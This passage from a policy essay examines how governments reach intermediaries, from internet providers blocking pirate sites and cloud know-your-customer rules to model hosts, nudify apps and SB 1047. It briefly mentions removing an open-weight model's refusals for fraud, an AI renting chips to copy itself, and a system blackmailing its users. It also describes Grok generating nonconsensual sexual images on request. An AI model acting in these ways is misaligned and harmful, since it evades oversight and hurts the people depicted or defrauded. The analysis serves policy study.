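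The market then split among many sites, and some operators moved their servers abroad, which made investigations harder because foreign sites were less likely to answer American requests for records. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by the GAO, the loss of Backpage significantly reduced the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers. The GAO couldn't separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the seizure, and the loss of investigative leads doesn't show that trafficking rose. But closing the intermediary removed a source of evidence about the people it served, which is the opposite of what a successful traceback does.

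### Blocking websites

When a pirate site is abroad and ignores complaints, a government can order internet providers to stop their customers from reaching it. Providers can refuse to look up the site's name, or they can block the numerical address of the server that hosts it.

British courts have ordered such blocks for more than a decade. When providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other pirate sites or got around the block, and they used legal services no more than before. Blocking many sites at once worked better. Danaher, Smith and Telang's *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) studied an order covering 53 sites in November 2014. Visits to those sites fell by 90 percent without any increase at unblocked ones, and total piracy among the affected users fell by 22 percent. Their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 percent. The film industry's trade body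 helped to fund the research centre behind the study, but the study compares heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites, which is a reasonable way to estimate the effect. The result also fits the evidence on how hard blocked sites are to replace, since a user can switch easily from one blocked site but less easily from 53. The study covers only a few months, so it doesn't show whether users later found new sites.

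Italy and Spain have used faster and cruder methods against illegal broadcasts of football. Italy's Piracy Shield, which began in February 2024, lets sports broadcasters and leagues list addresses that providers must block within 30 minutes. In October 2024 it blocked a Google Drive address, and people across the country couldn't download their files for several hours. *90th Minute* (Sommese et al., 2025) found that the system had affected hundreds of legitimate websites, while illegal streamers escaped by moving to new addresses.

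Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, during football matches. They act under a court order obtained by LaLiga, the national league. Thousands of websites can share one Cloudflare address, so businesses with no connection to football have lost visitors during matches. Pennsylvania's providers blocked innocent sites for much the same reason twenty years earlier. The Spanish court's approval didn't prevent the damage, because the owners of the unrelated websites weren't parties to the case.

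The United States has no general site-blocking law. Congress shelved a proposal called SOPA in 2012 after a protest in which, according to the R Street Institute's *ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy*, tens of thousands of websites went dark. In September 2026, six months after Cox, members of Congress introduced two bills that would each let copyright owners ask a federal court to make providers block foreign pirate sites.

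Representative Darrell Issa's bill would also cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another computer and can get around a block. Van der Sar reports in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that the bill would apply to VPNs with more than 100,000 American users but doesn't define how they should block sites. The rival DEFEND IP Act leaves out VPNs but covers more of the smaller internet providers, he reports in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*.

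The sponsors have tried to avoid Spain's problem. A 2025 bill that fed into the DEFEND IP Act would have required a court to check first that an order wouldn't interfere with lawful material, Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office says in *Rep. Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy*. In *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, Butler (2026), whose coalition includes libraries and start-ups, calls that bill's method "fundamentally broken" because it relies on blocking addresses and domains. The British results suggest that blocking can reduce piracy without the failures seen in Italy and Spain. But a court would need to know what else shares an address before ordering a block, and pirates can change addresses faster than courts can act.

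### Who is left to sue

The Supreme Court's ruling quickly affected other cases. On April 22, 2026, the record companies told judges that they had settled with Verizon and Optimum, formerly Altice USA, and asked for the cases to be dismissed. They had sought $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Film companies dropped similar cases against two smaller providers, RCN and WideOpenWest.

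Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the labels' last active piracy liability case. RCN accuses the labels of keeping the seven-year-old case alive to extract a settlement. The labels had not yet responded. Their case against Grande, in which a jury had awarded them $46.8 million, continues mainly because Grande wants a formal victory.

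The ruling shows that courts can stop plaintiffs from pursuing an easy target, but it is only partial evidence that they can reverse drift. The plaintiffs were private companies seeking damages, not an agency with a budget to defend. The Court also relied on what Congress had left out of the Copyright Act, and Congress can add what was missing. The bills of September 2026 would again require many of the same internet providers to act against piracy, this time through blocking orders that require no finding of fault. Cox doesn't affect duties that Congress has written into law, such as those of banks and telephone carriers. Even within intellectual property, Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* points out that trademark law has an older and potentially broader rule for intermediaries.

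Copyright owners can still sue the people who copy their work. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films, already files thousands of cases a year against individual internet subscribers, though embarrassment probably makes its defendants unusually willing to settle. Record companies have less reason to sue individuals again, since that strategy failed in 2008. Copyright owners can also sue large companies that make copies themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* suggests that direct liability may now get more attention. Music publishers suing the AI developer Anthropic dropped some claims, likely because of Cox, but kept others, according to Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026).

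Intermediaries that seek out pirates as customers also remain liable, but they can be nearly as hard to reach as the pirates. Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, once advertised servers as "DMCA-Ignored". The American broadcaster DISH accused it of disregarding more than 500 notices about illegal streams and won a default judgment of almost $42 million in November 2025. Van der Sar, in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, reports that the company later cited the Supreme Court's Cox decision in asking the court to cancel the judgment. The judge refused, partly because Cox hadn't changed the rules on vicarious liability, and the company's vicarious liability was enough on its own to support the award.

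DISH says it found at least 176 more violations on Virtual Systems' servers in about three months, despite a permanent injunction. The injunction did affect the host through another intermediary, its landlord. According to the host's own lawyer, a data centre in Seattle evicted it after DISH presented the court's order. Virtual Systems has since opened a new location in Warsaw.

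## Chips and cloud computing: does frontier AI have a chokepoint that holds?

Italy's illegal streamers got around blocking orders by moving to new addresses, which cost them very little. A company that loses the use of 20,000 AI chips can't recover so easily. This is the main reason researchers and governments see computing power, or compute, as a way to control frontier AI.

### The case for compute

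Supporters of using compute as a chokepoint make four points. Frontier-scale compute is easy to detect because it needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The owner of a chip can refuse to sell or rent it. The compute used in a training run can be measured by counting simple operations. And only a few firms design and make the chips, as Curl and Rozenshtein pointed out. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of a model, are much harder to control, since anyone with a copy can make another.

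Developers often rent their chips from compute providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these providers act as intermediaries between developers and the government, in four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** it records who used how much compute, so that investigators can connect a model to a real person or company after something goes wrong.
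- **Verifier:** it checks who its customers are and whether certain things they tell the government are true, such as the size of a training run.
- **Enforcer:** it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules, for example by training a model without a required licence.

Customers want security anyway, but they may leave a cloud provider that keeps records, runs checks and enforces rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

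A provider can do much of this without reading its customers' code or data. It has their billing details and basic technical information about how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job has used and to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. These records don't show what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check either, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data, unless researchers develop ways for customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

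*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers identify customers whose computing passes a threshold number of operations, keep records, and report any who match a high-risk profile. Providers could easily calculate the operations from the chip-hours they already bill for. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient, and providers would work together to catch customers trying to stay below it.

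Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than controlling chip sales alone. The United States can't recall a chip after exporting it or control what the buyer does with it, but a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers, which they thought might push China to rely on its own supply, where American officials would see much less. They also wanted providers to verify that each customer was a real legal entity, so that an AI system couldn't rent chips to run copies of itself.

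### What a provider would notice

Thresholds for AI rules usually count FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose each chip does about 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or some 69 million chip-hours. Adapting an existing model might take only 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth as many:

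| | Training a frontier model | Adapting an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 10^21 |
| Chip-hours | About 69 million | About 700 |
| Time needed | 145 days on 20,000 chips | 3.6 days on 8 chips |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | About $139 million | About $1,400 |

No provider could miss the larger job, because it would fill a big data centre for almost five months and the customer would have to negotiate for the space. A reporting threshold of 10^26 could therefore alert the government to a developer it hadn't heard of, or to a foreign military programme training a frontier model on rented chips.

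The smaller job would hardly stand out. Those 20,000 chips could complete 100,000 jobs of that size in the same 145 days. One customer might be teaching a model to read medical scans and another removing an open-weight model's refusals so that it would help with fraud, and the two jobs could look identical in billing records and hardware data.

A government could lower the threshold to 10^21 anyway. If each check cost $50, providers would spend $5 million checking the 100,000 customers. If one of them was planning a crime, the checks would produce 100,000 names and addresses but little evidence of which customer it was. Banks have a similar problem with suspicious activity reports, few of which name anyone the FBI is already investigating.

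The records would be more useful after a crime. If investigators found a harmful model and could link it to a particular provider, they could ask that provider who had rented the chips, much as a traceback identifies the customer behind a robocall. Providers would have to verify customers' identities and keep the records, but they wouldn't have to guess which customers were dangerous.

### Controls on customers and chips

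The United States has tried to regulate both cloud customers and chips, and has got much further with chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. According to the National Law Review, the rule would have required them to verify foreign customers' identities and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted access for certain foreign people or countries. The proposal didn't cover American customers, whereas Heim and colleagues wanted KYC to include those using compute on a frontier scale.

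The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Microsoft also asked for mandatory checks in December 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if cloud companies already had to make them.

In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. But a voluntary system depends on companies being willing to report paying customers, and the telephone carriers that ignored traceback requests suggest that the worst companies won't do it.

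The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for chips and some models' trained parameters. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In March 2026 the department also withdrew a draft that would have limited chip exports to any country without prior approval, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

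These changes left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

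The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The United States has therefore imposed a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on foreign data centres before imposing one on its own, and it can enforce the duty by threatening their supply of chips.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work together as one. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

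At the rate in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller projects than a frontier training threshold would. It is also based on the size of the computer rather than the work done on it, so it covers companies that run models as well as those that train them, though it still wouldn't cover the $1,400 adaptation.

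The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a law-abiding Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to keep chips with companies that American officials can reach, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage regardless of how carefully they check their customers.

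The timing might also suggest drift. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department push back on criticism, which gave officials a reason to act whether or not it would work. But the rule also had a sound justification, because renting had been an obvious gap since at least 2023, when Egan and Heim described it.

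### Microsoft's proposal

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft asked Congress for an AI safety law that would include know-your-customer checks by cloud companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes checks on anyone who obtains frontier-scale compute or special access to high-risk AI capabilities. Providers would find out who ultimately controls the access and watch for evasion or serious misuse. Governments would agree on minimum standards so that customers couldn't choose the least careful country.

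Microsoft has called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI since 2023. Checking access to capabilities is a useful addition to checking compute, because it might catch people who use too little compute to be noticed. A customer who asks to use a model's most advanced hacking skills stands out even if he spends only $100. But this works only for models that a company controls, not for those that people can download and run themselves.

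Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "legal limits" on AI's most dangerous capabilities (Associated Press, *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails*, 2026). He also suggested that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute private companies can use at the frontier. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 such compute should "maybe" be in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic (Constantin, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, 2026).

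Microsoft has a commercial interest in the details of its proposal because it sells compute, and *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) notes that open-weight models create demand for compute beyond a few large developers. Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from mandatory government testing, and Smith presents customer checks in the cloud as an extra layer of protection for them. Microsoft's customers could keep running those models, and Microsoft would be one of the companies checking the customers.

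The duty might also cost Microsoft less than its competitors. The company says it already makes such checks on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, an article on a small IT news site. Endicott (2026) writes in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that the company's push for rules looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals".

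Parts of the plan don't fit that interpretation. A limit on private compute would restrict Microsoft too, and the company says that large providers should share their checking tools with small ones. Heim and colleagues also expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers that can host very large jobs and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. Microsoft's proposal could affect more customers, since it covers special access to models as well as large amounts of compute. How much it would burden smaller firms depends mostly on how Congress defines "frontier-scale" and "high-risk".

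Smith's view of informal pressure is less clear. In July he complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after it used export controls against Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). In December he praised the administration for intervening "informally" to make developers delay releases or do more testing (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*). He may like the results but want them based on a statute, which would at least give companies a rule they could challenge in court.

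The law may not pass. KBY Technologies cites press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto it. Smith accepts that agencies may be slow, short of skilled staff or captured by the companies they oversee. In response, he proposes more public investment, objective regulators and review by judges. Capture is a particular risk for KYC, because the regulated companies would hold the records, run the checks and know far more than the agency about what normal use looks like.

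### What it takes to replace lost compute

The research on spam suggested that shutting down a service works best when the wrongdoer can't replace it quickly. By that test, compute is a strong chokepoint for anyone attempting a training run of 10^26 operations. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 20,000 chips would cost $800 million, and the buyer would still need a building and a power supply. But someone adapting a model for $1,400 could switch to another cloud provider the same day.

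Some of the most important developers, including Google and Meta, have their own data centres and don't have to rent computing power. A rule requiring a provider to know its customer achieves little when they are the same company. Heim and colleagues say a developer's internal computing should be treated like a customer's. This would formally close the gap, but the developer would be keeping records on itself, and the government would need to inspect it directly.

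Even a separate provider may be reluctant to act. The telephone carrier in the earlier example dropped a scammer because it earned only $20,000 from him, but a provider would receive about $139 million for a single frontier run. If it kept 30 percent as profit and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed roughly $83 million for an illegal job to lose money on average. Many providers also partner with the developers they would have to police, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

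Smuggling is another way around the controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. On December 8 the Associated Press reported an indictment alleging that a Chinese chief executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

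These are allegations, and they don't establish how many chips reached China. But at $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If one in fifteen reached China, that would be 20,000, enough for the 145-day run in the example. Chip controls can therefore stop most chips and still fail to prevent a country from training a frontier model. They would do more to limit how many such models it could train and how many people could use them.

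Foreign chips could eventually weaken the chokepoint more than smuggling does. China is building its own AI chip industry, and every restriction on American chips gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese ones. Heim and colleagues warn that unless other countries adopt similar rules, AI work will move to less strict ones. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion, but chip limits will matter less to a country that can buy good chips elsewhere.

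Developers may also need less compute to achieve the same result. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is 4 percent of the 69 million in the example. The 2.8 million excludes earlier experiments, so the whole project took more. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls.

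If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that first took 10^26 operations would take about 3×10^24 five years later, and the rent would fall from $139 million to around $4.3 million even if chip prices stayed the same. The government could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would have to watch many more companies. If it kept the threshold at 10^26, it would still catch the newest and largest models but miss people reproducing older ones.

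Compute controls are therefore better at delaying the spread of a dangerous ability than at preventing it. The delay is valuable if people use it. Microsoft recommends using the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems attackers could target, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities faster.

A training threshold also ignores the compute used to run a finished model. Extra compute while a model runs can make it better at hard problems, so its training compute may understate what it can do. Running many copies can also cause harm that one copy couldn't. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2×10^11 operations to produce each token, or fragment of a word. A thousand copies each writing 50 tokens a second would need 10^16 operations per second. That would take 25 chips at the rate in the training example, or 100 if the chips were a quarter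 as efficient at producing text.

Those 100 chips would cost $4,800 a day to rent. They would fall well below the 760-chip equivalent in the November rule, and no training threshold would apply to them. Egan and Heim left this kind of computing out of their scheme, though they suggested governments might oversee it later. A provider could probably tell that a customer was running a model, but not what the model was doing. The amount of compute would be a poor clue, because a popular homework app could easily use more than a criminal with a thousand automated hackers.

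## Model hosts, platforms and app stores: who can be reached once an AI tool is in circulation?

A cloud provider is unlikely to notice someone spending $1,400 to adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When that person uploads the result, the next company that could notice is the model host, such as Hugging Face, Civitai or GitHub. The uploader may use a pseudonym, so the host is often the only party the authorities can identify.

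Many adaptations are small add-on files called LoRAs, which steer a larger image model toward a particular style or person's face. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models advertised for purposes that hosts prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947. The 10,678 on Civitai averaged about 1,550 downloads each. Anyone who has a copy can keep using it after Civitai deletes the original.

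Sexual images made without consent are the best test case for who can be reached once an AI tool is in circulation, because governments and companies have acted against almost everyone involved: users, the makers of "nudify" apps, social networks, app stores, hosts and payment firms.

### How hosts decide what to remove

A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to guess what people will do with a model. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain that models are partly content, because they can reproduce material they were trained on, and partly tools with many uses.

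When the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face in 2022, the company had no policy that covered models. Kilcher had trained the model on a notoriously racist discussion board and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with stronger warnings and disabling the features that let visitors run it on the site. Staff later blocked it completely. Hugging Face's 2023 rules consider where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

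Hugging Face also enforces the licences that developers attach to their software, which can lead to over-compliance. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, because a licence on the underlying software banned political uses. The model could have produced satire that is lawful in many countries. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had asked for the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials were behind the request.

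In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images from photographs of women, after its creator had withdrawn it. Copycat versions were still on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub has a narrower rule for hacking tools. It acts when attackers use its servers to deliver malicious code, which lets security researchers keep sharing their work. GitHub can detect this misuse because it happens on its servers, but it can't detect someone making a fake nude of a classmate on a home computer.

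Civitai, which specialises in image models and reportedly had fewer than ten employees, began with almost no moderation. In 2023 it banned sexual depictions of real people, but it seems to have checked models by hand only if the uploader had labelled them as representing a real person or a child. Some users responded by saving models before Civitai could delete them, including one who reported spending an hour "downloading all the celebrities".

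### Where Civitai's models went

Civitai tightened its rules again on April 23, 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues found that the archive held 62 percent of the prohibited or restricted models created that month, and that 79 percent of those had arrived on April 24. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

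That year Civitai also lost its card processor, according to a press report listed in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency. Losing card payments hurts a pill seller on every sale, but many people download models for free, so a payment block can weaken the host without making its models harder to use.

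Civitai later banned all deepfakes of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites investigations suggesting that about 5,000 deepfake models then moved to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibit them.

Two studies counted deleted models that people could still download. Of the models Wang and colleagues identified on the archive, Civitai had removed 997, or 12 percent. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed links posted on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Almost all the sexual models they found were on one archive site, and the original host had deleted 63 percent of those at least once. The 63 percent figure may be higher because people link to an archive for things they can't get elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' sample was also mostly general sexual content, with only 935 models advertised for real people's likenesses.

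Neither percentage measures how often deletion works, because both studies started with models that were still available. If the archive had kept 997 deleted models, deletion would have made about 90 percent of the models hard to get had Civitai deleted 10,000, but only about 10 percent had it deleted 1,100. Measuring the effect on use would also require counting downloads, or images of victims, before and after a removal.

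The archive is also vulnerable because it relies on Hugging Face to store many of its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to just 424 accounts. Most of the collections had no description, which makes them hard for Hugging Face to find because it relies heavily on users' reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they delete so that other hosts can recognise copies. This would stop casual re-uploading, but a determined uploader can open another account and alter the file slightly to change its fingerprint.

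### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed on May 5, 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on 4chan and two other sites they did not name. They used activity in each site's ordinary pornography sections to estimate how active its deepfake or AI section would otherwise have been, then compared the estimate with actual activity over 23 weeks.

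| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. On 4chan, 86 percent of a sample of opening posts were requests for fake sexual images, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

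Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. That movement can explain only part of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Even if it was busier near the end, its users alone probably didn't add 737 posts a week to Site A. Better AI tools are another likely cause, since they would increase posting in the AI sections without affecting posting of the ordinary pornography used for comparison. The rise on Site A also started in March, before either event. The study gives good evidence that closing one large site didn't stop the growth, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase elsewhere.

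### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes how the law makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" intimate images of someone, real or synthetic, without consent. Websites and apps where users post content must also remove such an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026.

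The criminal half targets the responsible actor, but only for publishing an image, not making one. There is little sign that it deterred people on the forums researchers have studied. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data run to September 2025 and include the first four months after the Act was signed. Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one 4chan board, more than half of them showing people who weren't celebrities. A small group of active producers sustained the board, and the most prolific made 780 of the fakes. Investigators with limited time might therefore achieve more by identifying a few producers than by pursuing everyone who asks for an image.

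The platform half gives companies a reason to act that they lacked before. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier test on X in which researchers reported sexual images as nonconsensual and X removed none of them in three weeks. When the researchers complained about copyright instead, X removed images quickly, so it could evidently act fast when it had a legal reason to. The new penalty may also lead platforms to remove lawful images, as with copyright notices.

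The FTC first sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests, and was still encouraging victims to use it in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These steps don't measure how many images platforms removed or how quickly. Repeating the test on X would be an easy way to find out.

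The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer AI image tools, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. In its letter to nudify services, the FTC objects that they have no process for requesting the removal of images that appear on their platforms. The Take It Down Act is poorly suited to these companies, because a service could fix that problem by adding a form and continue undressing people in photographs. The FTC adds that it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might allow it to challenge the service itself.

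Minnesota has tried a more direct approach by banning nudification technology. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun nudify apps, argues that the ban is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If he is right, a narrower law aimed at services built or marketed for undressing real people would have a better chance of surviving in court.

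### Pressure on the app stores

California's law reaches further, covering anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the creation of nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and victims can sue third parties that help. This account comes from InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, relied on that law in July 2026 when he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). He wrote that both companies had kept processing payments for unlawful purchases despite almost a year of warnings. Apple said it had removed three apps and was closing their developers' accounts. It tightened its rules in October, according to *Apple updates App Store rules* (Moon, 2026).

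Finding nudify apps is much harder than removing ones that have already been named, which is easy. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 linked domains and apps, many posing as language tutors or workout coaches. Once downloaded, these apps contact a server that controls whether the nudify features appear, so Apple's reviewers may see only the harmless version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. At that rate, it could replace all 13 apps in Chiu's letters within days. Tsai points out that Apple had already banned such apps, and doubts that stronger wording will help if reviewers can't detect the hidden features.

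The stores also earn commissions from these apps, which Chiu estimated in the millions of dollars. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a combined figure of $3.9 billion, but this appears to include Grok, which many people use for other purposes. Because Apple and Google handle the payments, they should have records of where the developers' share goes. Those records could lead investigators to the people behind the network, just as carriers' records can lead them to robocallers.

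### When the platform makes the image

Before Grok, someone who wanted to post a fake nude had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image and publish it somewhere else. In December 2025 xAI let users of X, Musk's social network, edit images with Grok. They could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images in the following weeks. Cui and colleagues cite a figure of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

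In early 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. X restricted image generation to a paid tier, which one audit criticised for making money from the feature without fixing the problem. Fontana and colleagues then examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image. They confirmed that Grok had made an intimate image on request in 1,526 of them, about 3 percent. In 57 of those, users said they were the person pictured, so they may have consented.

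The study shows that the abuse continued after X restricted the feature, but it has no comparable figure from before, so we can't tell how much the restrictions helped. Its definition is also broader than the Act's is likely to be. Some of the requests were for bikinis or tighter clothes, and platforms may have no duty to remove the resulting images.

X could do much more about this than Hugging Face can do about a downloaded model. X could suspend the nine accounts responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases. X and xAI can also refuse a request before Grok makes the picture, delete the picture afterwards, and change the model to decline similar requests. Hugging Face can't see the requests people make to a model on their own computers.

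Some firms fall between these positions because they run other people's models for customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the prohibited or restricted models available through two such services. These firms choose which models to offer and produce each image on their own computers, so they could filter requests, which a host that only stores the files can't do.

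## AI developers: responsible, or only easy to reach?

Unlike a cloud provider or a model host, a frontier developer can change how its model behaves. This is the main reason to hold frontier developers responsible for what their models do, rather than treat them as another intermediary. But they are also large companies with offices and money, so an agency that only wanted an easy target would choose them too.

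### The dispute over SB 1047

The two sides argued over this in California in 2024, in the debate about a bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer's carelessness led to such an event, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

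Supporters could say that a developer makes choices no carrier or bank makes. It decides what a model learns, which requests the model refuses and when to release it. If the developer's own tests show that a model can help with a serious attack and the developer still releases it with weak safeguards, the developer is at fault, unlike the taxi driver who unknowingly carried a burglar. Users often can't detect a model's dangerous behaviors, which form during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that blackmails or defrauds its own users, where a law regulating those users would make little sense. A developer can also fix a flaw once for everybody. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that applications can inherit the underlying model's weaknesses, and they think developers and deployers are best placed to prevent unpredictable failures.

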